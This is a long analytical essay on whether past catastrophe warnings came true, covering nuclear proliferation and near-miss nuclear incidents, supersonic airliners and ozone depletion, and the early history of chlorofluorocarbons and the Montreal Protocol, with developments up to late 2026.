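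India called the nuclear device it tested in 1974 peaceful, but the test showed that a country outside both Cold War blocs could build one. Supplier countries agreed on a list of nuclear goods that they would export only under IAEA inspection, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules. By 1975 the Non-Proliferation Treaty had grown from 46 members to 91. After 1974 only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons.

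The treaty may not deserve the credit, because a country that does not want nuclear weapons gives up nothing by signing. Members would therefore have fewer weapons programmes than non-members even if the treaty had no effect.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used countries' records of joining other treaties to estimate how willing each was to accept treaty commitments, and adjusted for this when comparing NPT members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than a simple count, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because no dataset directly records whether a government privately wants the bomb. A government that readily joins treaties on trade and human rights may still want it, and one that rarely joins them may not.

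The treaty did not stop every member that wanted a weapon, since Iraq, Libya and North Korea all ran secret programmes while belonging to it. It more plausibly helps indirectly, by making cheating riskier through inspections and by giving governments that want to abstain more confidence that their neighbours are abstaining too.

### Guarantees and threats

An American promise of protection gave many industrial countries much of the security that their own nuclear weapons would have provided. According to Yusuf, US intelligence analysts judged in 1960 that European countries able to build such weapons would refrain as long as they believed that promise. The Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its Warsaw Pact allies. Gartzke and Kroenig report that a 2014 study by Bleek and Eric Lorber supports the idea that nuclear guarantees make their recipients less inclined to build weapons.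 As with the treaty, this evidence calls for caution, because great powers choose whom to protect. But they often protect countries in danger, which have more reason than most to want nuclear weapons, and that bias would make guarantees look less effective than they are.

A country that protected others could also threaten to withdraw its protection. In *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), Miller argued that American sanctions worked mainly as threats. Laws passed in the later 1970s required the United States to cut aid to countries that imported certain sensitive technology or tested a nuclear device. Sanctions have a poor reputation because sanctioned countries, such as Pakistan and North Korea, often continued their nuclear programs. Miller replies that these countries had the least to lose or the strongest motives, while those that depended on the United States mostly never started such programs.

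The argument is persuasive but hard to check, since a government that drops an idea early leaves few documents. US resolve to stop proliferation has also varied. The United States cut aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment work, but resumed it within a few years because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and Pakistan did eventually get the bomb.

### Sweden and South Korea

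Two countries that stopped short did so for very different reasons.

Sweden started weapons research soon after the Second World War. It had its own uranium, capable industry and a policy of neutrality that ruled out joining NATO. In the 1950s its military commanders openly favoured a small arsenal for use against a Soviet invasion, and both the 1957 and 1960 US estimates named Sweden as a leading candidate. But the governing Social Democrats were split, and the party's women's federation strongly opposed the weapons. Around 1960 the government put off the decision and limited the work, at least officially, to research on defending the country against nuclear attack. Officers had begun to see that a bomb would take money from aircraft and other conventional forces, and by the mid-1960s the military had largely lost interest. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968 and ratified it in 1970.

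The treaty came too late to be the main cause, although Swedish leaders' hope for an international agreement may have made delay easier. American protection is harder to rule out. Sweden was neutral and had no formal promise of American help, but its officials had some reason to expect it if the Soviet Union attacked. Without that expectation the decision would have been closer, but Sweden probably still would not have built nuclear weapons, given the cost and the split in the governing party.

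South Korea had much more to fear. In 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions there, and President Park Chung Hee wondered whether the other would follow. He began a secret weapons programme and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France, which could separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. After India's test, American officials looked harder at such purchases and realised what the plant was for. Under American pressure, South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975, but it kept trying to buy the plant. It cancelled the order only in early 1976, after the United States made clear that both the alliance and the financing for South Korea's next power reactor were at risk.

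Without the American threats, South Korea would very likely have got the plant, and quite possibly the bomb. The treaty alone did not hold it back. South Korean interest revived after the cancellation, when President Jimmy Carter proposed withdrawing the remaining American ground troops, a plan he later shelved. Unlike Sweden's decision, which has needed little to sustain it, South Korea's has depended on the United States keeping its promises.

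### The forecast of nuclear war

Many people expected the nuclear weapons that did exist to go off. In December 1960 the British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that the world could either accept the risks of limiting nuclear arms, starting with a test ban, or see the arms race speed up and other countries join it. If the arms race continued, he said, it was certain that some of the bombs would explode within ten years at most, through accident, folly or madness.

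A partial test ban followed in 1963, so Snow's condition was not fully met. But the arms race continued, China joined it, and testing moved underground. Most of what Snow thought would make a disaster certain happened, but no nuclear weapon has exploded in war or by accident since 1945.

An accidental nuclear explosion nearly happened within a month. On 24 January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps that would normally arm it. A weapons safety engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a nuclear explosion.

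The best-known cases are false alarms and misread signals:

- On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to surface. They did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account the captain ordered the torpedo readied, and a senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped to calm the captain down. Other Soviet veterans doubt that it came so close.
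- On 9 November 1979 data from a training exercise got into the live American warning system and appeared to show a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found nothing.
- On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on the way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and reported a malfunction. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket engines.

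In *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), the London institute Chatham House examined 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 in which it judged that nuclear use had come close. Some came much closer than others. The submarine B-59 had a nuclear weapon on board, while Petrov could not have launched anything, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had reported an attack.

### Deterrence or luck

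The usual explanation for the absence of nuclear war is deterrence, in which each side holds back because it expects the other to retaliate. In 1983, when most experts were gloomy, the American scholar Michael Mandelbaum correctly predicted that the superpowers would keep their weapons and "continue to deter each other" (quoted in Yusuf). Deterrence helps to explain why Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev both looked for a way out of the Cuban missile crisis. It also mattered during the false alarms, because officers who thought no sane enemy would attack had reason to distrust a screen that showed an attack.

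But deterrence cannot stop a faulty switch from detonating a falling bomb. It also does not easily explain why the United States lost a war in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons on an enemy that had none. Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), argues that leaders had come to see using them as morally and politically unacceptable, which is a form of restraint. Remediation also contributed, as engineers gave later weapons better safety devices and locks, and the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link after the Cuban crisis so that their leaders could communicate quickly.

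Benoît Pelopidas thinks that even together, these factors don't fully explain why nuclear war hasn't happened. In *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), he argued that the outcome of some crises depended on things nobody controlled, and that scholars and officials who leave out luck have become overconfident about managing the next crisis. McNamara, defense secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, also came to believe that luck had prevented a nuclear war.

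One reply is that what looks like luck may reflect several layers of backup. If Petrov had believed the satellite, someone else might have caught the error. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) gives reasons to doubt that such backups are dependable. Sagan found that safeguards in the American nuclear forces sometimes interacted in ways nobody had foreseen, and that organisations had reasons to play down their own near misses, which made it harder to learn from them.

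Whether the world was fairly safe or lucky depends on how likely each of Chatham House's 13 incidents was to end in nuclear use, which nobody can measure. If each carried an independent 1% chance, the chance of getting through them all was 0.99<sup>13</sup>, or about 88%. At 5% each, it was 0.95<sup>13</sup>, or about 51%.

The years without a nuclear war do not show how high the risk was either. Suppose the annual risk had been constant since 1949, when the Soviet Union got the bomb. At 0.1% a year, the chance of 77 years without a nuclear war is about 93%. At 1% a year, it is about 46%. That outcome is only twice as likely under the lower figure, so someone who began with a strong view either way has little reason to change it. At 4% a year, the chance falls to about 4%, so risks much above that are hard to believe. Snow's forecast of near-certain war within a decade would imply a constant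 risk of well over 30% a year, which was plainly wrong.

### Where both risks stand in late 2026

Iran is the hardest current case. It belongs to the NPT and says its nuclear programme is peaceful, though the IAEA and Western governments say it had an organised weapons programme until 2003. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They began striking Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

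The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but it also ended most of the inspections. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the IAEA has inspected only one Iranian site since June 2025, the Bushehr power plant. The agency cannot verify what has become of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which is a short technical step from weapons grade and enough for up to ten bombs. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report in which the agency says it is "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the first strikes. Inspectors have never seen the plant and do not know exactly where it is.

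Military force has set back Iran's ability to make a bomb but may well have increased its desire for one. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that members of Iran's parliament debated leaving the NPT in November 2026. The head of its national security committee said that parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the country's leaders decided to leave, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026). The leaders had not made that decision by late November.

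Iran also divided the NPT's 2026 review conference, which members usually hold every five years. It ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as the previous two had. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the final draft had dropped an earlier condemnation of the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous" for the NPT regime.

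That may be too gloomy. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that each of the three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, and delegates in 2026 still declared general support for the treaty. The treaty's obligations stay in force whether or not a conference agrees on a text. But Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds that members are still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

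New START, the last treaty limiting the largest nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026. It had capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each, though Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Shortly before the treaty expired, a Belfer Center analysis cited other strains: China's growing arsenal, Russian nuclear threats over Ukraine, and North Korea's threats to use nuclear weapons first.

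Meanwhile, some American allies and partners are reconsidering their position on nuclear weapons. The think tank CNAS (2026) identifies South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey as potential proliferators. In a 2022 poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, 71% of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons. South Korea now has one of the world's largest civil nuclear industries, so it would face far fewer technical obstacles to building the bomb than Park's programme did.

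### Verdict

Nuclear weapons spread slowly mainly because most countries did not want them enough, and because the United States and the Soviet Union made other countries want them less or made them harder or riskier to pursue. The forecasts rested partly on the false premise that countries able to build the bomb would generally do so, which was already doubtful when Kennedy spoke. Even without a treaty or American pressure, there would probably not have been 25 nuclear states by the 1970s.

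If the United States had offered no guarantees and made no threats, several more states would probably have nuclear weapons today. South Korea and Taiwan are the most likely, since both began programmes and stopped under American pressure, and West Germany might have made a different choice in the 1960s. Removing only the NPT would probably have mattered less at first and more later, as inspections improved and abstaining became normal. Removing both the American policies and the treaty would have done more damage than the sum of the two effects, because each country's restraint depends partly on its neighbours'. With better-run programmes or easier technology, Iraq might have got the bomb before the 1991 Gulf War ended its effort, and Libya might have got one too, but overall luck played a smaller part than policy.

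Kennedy's warning helped to prevent what it predicted. The hazard was real, and fear of it contributed to the treaty and the export controls. But Sweden's case shows that there would have been some restraint anyway.

The absence of nuclear war is much harder to explain. Without deterrence, a war between the superpowers would probably have been more likely, and without better safety devices, an accidental explosion certainly would have been, but nobody knows by how much. Nor can anyone show that the known causes were enough on their own, and the Goldsboro and B-59 incidents are good reasons to think that luck also helped.

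Neither danger has passed. Great Decisions (2026) describes the non-proliferation regime as voluntary self-restriction that countries keep up because they feel safer with it than without it. Iran and South Korea now have more reason to doubt that it makes them safer than they did ten years ago. The luck that helped prevent nuclear war in past crises may also be absent in the next one.

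## Supersonic airliners and the ozone layer

In June 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would help develop an airliner that flew faster than sound. Britain and France had already agreed to build Concorde together, and the Soviet Union was working on the Tupolev Tu-144. The American project, usually called the SST (for "supersonic transport"), was more ambitious than either. Boeing won the competition to build it at the end of 1966. Its aircraft would carry more than 200 passengers at 2.7 times the speed of sound, about 20 kilometres up. The government agreed to pay most of the development costs, and officials expected airlines to buy about 500.

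Opponents of supersonic airliners at first complained mainly about sonic booms. In 1970 scientists warned that water vapour from the exhaust might thin the ozone layer, and in 1971 the chemist Harold Johnston warned that nitrogen oxides from the engines could destroy about half of it. Only the ozone warnings predicted a catastrophe, but the booms helped to keep the fleets small.

### Sonic booms over Oklahoma City

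An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves, which merge on the way down into two sudden changes in pressure. People on the ground hear a sonic boom, a crack like thunder. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it stays supersonic, so a supersonic flight across the United States would be heard along a strip roughly 80 kilometres wide.

The Federal Aviation Agency (FAA, now the Federal Aviation Administration) wanted to know how much exposure to sonic booms the public would accept. Between February and July 1964, Air Force jets produced 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City, about eight a day. According to the FAA's *MMAC Celebrates 75 Years*, most measured 1 to 2 pounds per square foot, at most about a thousandth of normal air pressure. About 11% exceeded the intended limit of 2 pounds.

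Oklahoma City was a favourable place for the test. One in four local jobs was in aircraft manufacturing, and the Chamber of Commerce held a celebratory dinner when the FAA chose the city, according to Slate's *Oklahoma City sonic boom tests terrified residents in 1964* (2014). Even so, residents made 655 complaints in the first week. By the end of the test, the FAA had received 12,389 calls and letters, according to News 9's *Mysterious 'Boom' Comes 50 Years After Infamous Oklahoma Sonic Boom Study*. Gizmodo reports that residents filed 4,629 damage claims and that 40% of those polled believed the booms had damaged their homes, though 73% said they could live with eight booms a day.

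Much of the reported damage probably had other causes. The FAA found that booms below 5 pounds per square foot did no discernible damage to structurally sound buildings, and the Air Force paid only about 6% of the claims. But about a quarter of residents could not accept the booms, even though their city depended on aviation and the jets flew only in daylight. A national fleet would have exposed tens of millions of people to booms, some of them at night.

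### How exhaust can destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, where ultraviolet sunlight splits ordinary oxygen molecules and the loose atoms join intact ones to make ozone. At sea-level pressure, the whole layer would be about three millimetres thick, yet it absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer.

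Ordinary airliners cruise at 9 to 12 kilometres, where weather soon removes much of their exhaust. A supersonic airliner cruising at 20 kilometres would release its exhaust into the stratosphere, where it can stay for years.

Scientists worried first about water vapour, because it breaks up into fragments that attack ozone. In 1970 Halstead Harrison, who worked for Boeing, calculated that the exhaust of a large fleet might reduce ozone by 3.8%. Scientists who met that summer for the Study of Critical Environmental Problems considered the effects of 500 supersonic airliners and also emphasized water, according to *Pollution of the stratosphere*, a review of the subject.

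They gave less weight to nitrogen oxides, which form when the heat of an engine makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine. Johnston, in *Catalytic Reduction of Stratospheric Ozone by Nitrogen Oxides*, objected that their effect was very large and "may not 'be neglected'". A nitric oxide molecule (NO) can destroy ozone in two steps:

- NO + O<sub>3</sub> → NO<sub>2</sub> + O<sub>2</sub>
- NO<sub>2</sub> + O → NO + O<sub>2</sub>

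In the first reaction, nitric oxide takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and becomes nitrogen dioxide. In the second, the nitrogen dioxide gives that atom to a free oxygen atom, which might otherwise have formed new ozone, and becomes nitric oxide again. Because nitric oxide acts as a catalyst, one molecule can destroy many ozone molecules before other reactions bind it into other compounds or the air carries it down to where rain can remove it.

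Johnston concluded in *Science* in August 1971 that 500 SSTs flying at 20 kilometres for two years could cut the ozone layer by about half, because they would roughly double the nitrogen oxides in the stratosphere. He acknowledged that engines might turn out cleaner than expected, and that air movements made the size of the loss hard to calculate.

### What Congress voted on

By the time Johnston's paper appeared, Congress had ended the American project. The Senate first voted against funding it in December 1970, by 52 to 41. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *FY 1971 DOT Appropriations Act* (2023), negotiators from the two chambers then restored the money, the Senate rejected their compromise, and a stopgap law funded the project until 31 March 1971.

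On 2 March James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist at the University of Arizona, told a House subcommittee that water vapour from SSTs would thin the ozone layer and cause thousands of extra skin cancers a year. One supporter of the project ridiculed McDonald for also studying flying saucers. Senator William Proxmire, the project's leading opponent, repeated the skin cancer claim the night before the House voted, according to The Harvard Crimson's *House Votes Down SST, 218-204*. President Nixon, who wanted $290 million for two prototypes, meanwhile telephoned undecided members. On 18 March the House voted to end the funding by 217 to 204, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 92nd Congress > House > Vote 14*. The Senate agreed six days later, by 51 to 46.

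The House would have kept the project if seven members had switched sides, so McDonald's testimony may have decided that vote. It cannot explain the Senate majority against the project, which already existed three months before he testified. Harrison's calculation was public by December, and a few senators may have considered ozone, but there were many other reasons to vote no. Economists who agreed on little else, including Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, opposed the subsidy, and campaigners had been organizing against sonic booms since 1967. House members also had to vote on the record in 1971, while earlier rules had let them vote anonymously on such amendments.

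Some of the speeches were also mainly about money. An opponent quoted in the Congressional Record (1971) for 12 March disclaimed any "ecological extremism" and instead disputed forecasts that cancellation would cost 150,000 jobs, that an SST would do twice the work of a Boeing 747, and that a tenth of Americans would be customers by 1985. On 17 March Representative Jack Brooks told the House that the public would invest over $1 billion and would recover it only if the aircraft met certain specifications (Congressional Record, 1971).

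The project briefly revived in May, when the House voted 201 to 195 to continue it with money meant for closing it down, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *SST II* (1971). Fear of skin cancer had evidently not produced a firm majority against the aircraft. Boeing's chairman then said that restarting work would cost at least another $500 million. On 19 May the Senate voted 58 to 37 to remove the money the House had approved, $85.3 million (Voteview, *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 54*). A draft of Johnston's paper had reached the newspapers by then and may have moved a few senators, but the margin was wide and Boeing's new price was enough reason to vote against the project.

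Cost and noise would therefore probably have ended the American SST even without the ozone warnings, which may have ended it some months sooner.

### Why airlines did not want Concorde

Congress could not cancel Concorde. Airlines had taken options to buy more than 70, but Pan Am and TWA let theirs lapse at the end of January 1973, and most of the others followed. Pan Am complained that Concorde had less range, carried less and cost more to run than the new wide-bodied jets.

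Pan Am's decision came before the oil crisis that people often blame, since oil prices did not jump until October 1973. It also came before the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the United States in March 1973. The ban may still have influenced the airlines, because the FAA had proposed it in 1970 and they had every reason to expect it. In *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the FAA explains that it prohibited supersonic speed itself because researchers in 1973 could not identify a level of boom that the public would accept. Other countries had similar rules, which largely confined Concorde's supersonic flying to routes over the sea.

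Only British Airways and Air France bought Concorde, and they operated 14 aircraft between them from 1976 to 2003. It carried about 100 passengers and used roughly as much fuel to cross the Atlantic as a 747 carrying four times as many. British Airways eventually made an operating profit by charging very high fares, but only because British and French taxpayers had paid for its development and never got their money back.

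The Soviet Union is a rough comparison, since its government did not need a profit and allowed the Tu-144 to fly supersonically over land, between Moscow and Alma-Ata. The aircraft carried passengers for only seven months, on 55 flights. It was unreliable and used a lot of fuel, so permission to make sonic booms over land was not enough to create a fleet. But the Tu-144 was a worse aircraft than Concorde, so its failure does not show how many Concordes airlines would have bought if they could have flown them supersonically from New York to Los Angeles.

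### How the predicted ozone loss changed

In the autumn of 1971, at Congress's request, the US Department of Transportation set up the Climatic Impact Assessment Program to study the effects of high-altitude aircraft. Its scientists and their counterparts abroad measured nitrogen oxides in the stratosphere for the first time, determined the rates of the important reactions in laboratories and built better models. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulated 500 SSTs flying eight hours a day, and Time's *Pre-Mortem on the SST* (1974) reported that the results supported the fears of 1971.

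The programme reported in January 1975 that the roughly 30 Concordes and Tu-144s then planned would have too small an effect to detect, but that a large fleet could do serious harm unless its engines were much cleaner. In models from this period, a large fleet typically reduced ozone by around 10%, far less than Johnston had estimated but still enough to cause many skin cancers. British, French and Australian studies similarly concluded that the effect could be significant, depending on how many aircraft flew and how high.

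Two years later, Carleton Howard and Kenneth Evenson remeasured a reaction that most of the models had included at far too slow a rate:

HO<sub>2</sub> + NO → OH + NO<sub>2</sub>

A reaction that produces nitrogen dioxide turned out to be about 40 times faster than earlier estimates. Sunlight splits nitrogen dioxide, and the freed oxygen atom can then form ozone, so nitrogen oxides from aircraft could make ozone in the lower stratosphere as well as destroy it. With the new rate, some models predicted no ozone loss. Poppoff, Whitten and colleagues at NASA calculated that 100 aircraft cruising at 20 kilometres would increase total ozone by 0.03% to 0.12%.

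After 1978, when someone might reasonably have called the warning's premise false, chemists corrected other reaction rates and the models again predicted ozone loss. By 1989, calculations for 500 aircraft flying at 22 kilometres with the engines then in use gave a global loss of about 20%.

Recent estimates of ozone loss are mostly smaller than earlier ones and depend heavily on flight altitude. Eastham, Fritz and colleagues (2022) simulated 42 years of the atmosphere with each of two possible fleets. Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Potential Impacts on Ozone and Climate From a Proposed Fleet*, modelled a much larger fleet, meant to represent the largest the market might support in 2050.

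| Fleet | Cruise altitude | Fuel burned per year | Loss of global ozone |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 450 aircraft at Mach 1.6 | 15–17 km | 19 million tonnes | 0.046% |
| About 165 aircraft at Mach 2.2 | 18–20 km | 15 million tonnes | 0.78% |
| About 6,800 aircraft at Mach 2.2 (Zhang and colleagues) | Similar to the fleet above | 122 million tonnes | 0.74% |

In the 2022 study, the faster fleet did 17 times as much damage while burning less fuel. Its engines produced about twice as much nitrogen oxide per tonne of fuel, but altitude mattered more. Johnston's cycle needs loose oxygen atoms, and there are more of them higher up, where ultraviolet light is stronger. Exhaust also stays longer at greater heights. Lower down, ozone-producing reactions cancel much of the loss, and at about 14 kilometres the net effect of nitrogen oxides is close to zero.

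The models are still so uncertain that, in the last two rows of the table, they predict almost the same damage from fleets of very different sizes. Eastham, Wuebbles and colleagues (2025) compared these two results in *CAEP ISG Update on Understanding of Potential Impacts of Supersonic Aircraft*, a review for the UN's civil aviation agency, and concluded that one model is roughly five times as sensitive to nitrogen oxides as the other.

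The larger fleet would emit about 1.8 million tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year, close to the amount modellers in the 1970s assumed when they predicted ozone losses of around 10%. Even if the true loss were five times what Zhang and colleagues found, it would be under 4%. The comparison is rough, because altitudes and the other gases in the atmosphere also affect the loss. But it suggests that Johnston was right about the mechanism and overestimated the loss by a factor of ten or more.

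The earlier worry about water vapour also had some basis. For aircraft at 19 kilometres with very clean engines, most of the predicted ozone loss comes from water, according to the IPCC's *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere*. Eastham, Fritz and colleagues found that removing sulphur from the fuel would halve the ozone loss from the slower fleet, but would also remove a haze of particles that cools the climate. The next international assessment of ozone science is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*.

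### The return of supersonic flight

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to lift the ban on supersonic flight over land. The order set a deadline of 3 December 2025, but the FAA did not publish its proposal until 2 July 2026 (Greenberg Traurig, *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*, 2026). Under the proposal, airlines could fly at any speed if the boom at the ground stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot, about a tenth or less of a typical boom in the Oklahoma City tests. The FAA must also set final noise standards, including limits for take-off and landing, by June 2027.

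Congress is considering a similar change. The House passed a bill in March 2026 (Office of Rep. Troy Nehls, *House Passes Nehls' Bill to Allow for Supersonic Flight*, 2026), and a Senate committee approved it in July. As of August 2026, the bill had not become law and the FAA's rule was still a proposal.

In February 2025, the American company Boom Supersonic used a small test aircraft to show one way to meet the proposed limit. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, which bends shock waves upwards. If the aircraft flies high enough and not too fast, the shock waves turn back before they reach the surface. The technique depends on the weather and works only up to about Mach 1.3, so it would save much less time than flying at Concorde's Mach 2.

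NASA is trying to make supersonic flight quieter. Its X-59 has a long, thin shape that keeps the shock waves from merging, so people should hear a soft thump. *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft* (Rowe, 2026) reported in June that NASA was testing the plane. NASA plans to fly it over towns and ask residents what they think, much as the FAA did in 1964. But the proposed American rule would prohibit thumps above 0.11 pounds per square foot, and the UN agency does not expect to finish a standard for quieter booms until 2031.

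The proposed FAA limit covers only noise, and a quiet aircraft can still damage ozone. Boom's planned airliner, Overture, is meant to cruise at Mach 1.7 and an altitude of about 18 kilometres, the bottom of the range in which Eastham, Fritz and colleagues found the larger loss. A few dozen of these aircraft would do little harm, but several hundred could do more harm than the slower fleet in the table.

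Airlines will probably not buy so many. United Airlines announced in 2021 that it planned to buy 15 Overtures, but another developer, Aerion, closed the same year. Eastham, Wuebbles and colleagues expect supersonic aircraft to emit more than three times as much carbon dioxide per passenger-kilometre as ordinary ones, which implies a similar increase in fuel use. They also question whether enough passengers would pay the higher fares, especially if the aircraft had to fly part of the way at ordinary speeds.

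### Verdict

Supersonic airliners did not seriously damage the ozone layer because airlines bought so few of them. Poor economics were the main reason, and limits on sonic booms made them worse. If Congress had kept funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, Boeing would have built two prototypes, but it would still have needed airlines to order hundreds of aircraft that were expensive to run and could not fly supersonically over land. Without the ban on supersonic flight over land, airlines might have bought dozens more Concordes, but probably not hundreds, because each one used so much fuel. If supersonic flight had been both cheap and free of noise limits, a fleet of 500 would have been quite plausible.

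Johnston's premise was only partly right. Such a fleet might well have destroyed a few per cent of the ozone layer, enough to cause many thousands of extra skin cancers a year, but probably not half of it. Governments would also have had the 1975 findings before most of the aircraft entered service, and could have required cleaner engines or lower cruising altitudes, though nobody knows whether they would have.

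Supersonic fleets stayed small because of decisions that had little to do with ozone, so the warning did little to prevent the damage it predicted. This is less reassuring than if governments had acted on the science, because a lack of profit doesn't always stop a technology. Investors sometimes fund one before it makes money, as they have with AI.

Johnston's work mattered more for chlorofluorocarbons than for supersonic airliners. In 1974, chemists showed that chlorine could destroy ozone in a similar cycle, and companies were already selling these gases, which would carry chlorine into the stratosphere.

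## Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

Refrigerator makers adopted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 because the alternatives, such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, were poisonous and sometimes leaked. CFCs do not burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing. By the early 1970s companies were making nearly a million tonnes a year for spray cans, refrigerators, plastic foam and solvents. In 1971 the British scientist James Lovelock took a detector he had designed on a voyage to Antarctica and found CFC-11, one of the most common CFCs, all along the route. The amount in the air was roughly equal to all the CFC-11 that companies had ever made. Lovelock wrote in 1973 that its presence was "no conceivable hazard".

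Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, wondered where CFCs would end up. Rain does not wash them out of the air, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere does not break them down, so they drift upwards for years. Above most of the ozone layer, energetic ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. Chlorine destroys ozone in a two-step cycle like the one Johnston had described for nitric oxide, and one atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before the air carries it back down.

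Molina and Rowland argued in *Nature* in June 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone. They estimated that CFCs last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere, so ozone loss would continue for decades after production stopped. Later that year, they estimated that the loss would eventually reach 7% to 13% if companies kept making CFCs at the same rate.

### From spray cans to the ozone hole

Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use, and they were easy to give up. Many shoppers switched to roll-ons and pump sprays, and in 1975 the manufacturer S. C. Johnson said it would stop using CFCs. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar action. The European Community only capped production capacity and cut CFC use in spray cans by about 30%. Spray cans were still a major use there in the mid-1980s, although the hydrocarbon gases that had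 replaced CFCs in America were cheaper.

CFCs were harder to replace in their other uses, and industry fought to keep them. DuPont, the largest producer, had promised in a 1975 newspaper advertisement to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they harmed health by depleting ozone, but it disputed the existing evidence. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limits on the remaining uses in 1980, producers and users formed a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. The Reagan administration let the proposal lapse.

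The science also seemed to be turning in the industry's favour. As chemists corrected reaction rates, the US National Academy of Sciences changed its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 7% in 1976 to 16.5% in 1979, 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. In 1984, someone could reasonably have called the warning exaggerated.

In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that about a third of the ozone above their station at Halley Bay was disappearing every spring. The loss had begun in the late 1970s. A NASA satellite had recorded it too, but the processing software had flagged the readings as possible errors because they were so low.

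No model had predicted the ozone hole, because the models included only reactions between gases. In winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps air over Antarctica, and the air gets cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Most stratospheric chlorine is normally bound in compounds that don't destroy ozone, but these compounds react on the surfaces of cloud particles and release chlorine gas. Spring sunlight splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which destroy much of the ozone within weeks. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed the cloud reactions in 1986, and in September 1987 research aircraft found high levels of chlorine monoxide, a product of the ozone-destroying cycle, where ozone was depleted.

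Molina and Rowland were right that chlorine from chlorofluorocarbons would destroy ozone, but the worst damage came sooner than they expected, in a place and through reactions they had not considered.

### The treaty

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before the results of that year's research flights into the Antarctic ozone hole were public. Negotiators had deliberately left the hole out of their calculations because nobody could yet prove what caused it, though public alarm about it probably helped them reach an agreement.

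The original treaty only required industrial countries to freeze their use of CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the 1990s, and it gave developing countries ten more years. Members soon strengthened it. In London in 1990 they agreed to end production in industrial countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. Members can tighten limits on a gas the treaty already covers by a vote that binds all of them, so each country doesn't have to ratify the change. Panels of scientists report to the members at least every four years.

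Most of the benefit came from these later changes. Slaper and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 1996 that skin cancer rates in the United States and north-west Europe would roughly quadruple by 2100 with no restrictions and double under the 1987 terms. Under the Copenhagen terms, the rates would peak around 2060 at about 10% above normal.

Few people expected the treaty to do so well. Richard Stolarski, a NASA scientist who had studied chlorine and ozone since the early 1970s, told NASA Earth Observatory that he hadn't expected it because he was naive about the politics. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett explained the success mainly by what countries stood to gain. The EPA had estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other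 country acted, the same cuts would have brought the United States about $1.4 trillion. These figures are very rough because the EPA counted benefits as far ahead as 2165, but the benefits of acting alone would exceed the cost even if the EPA had overestimated them by a factor of 60.

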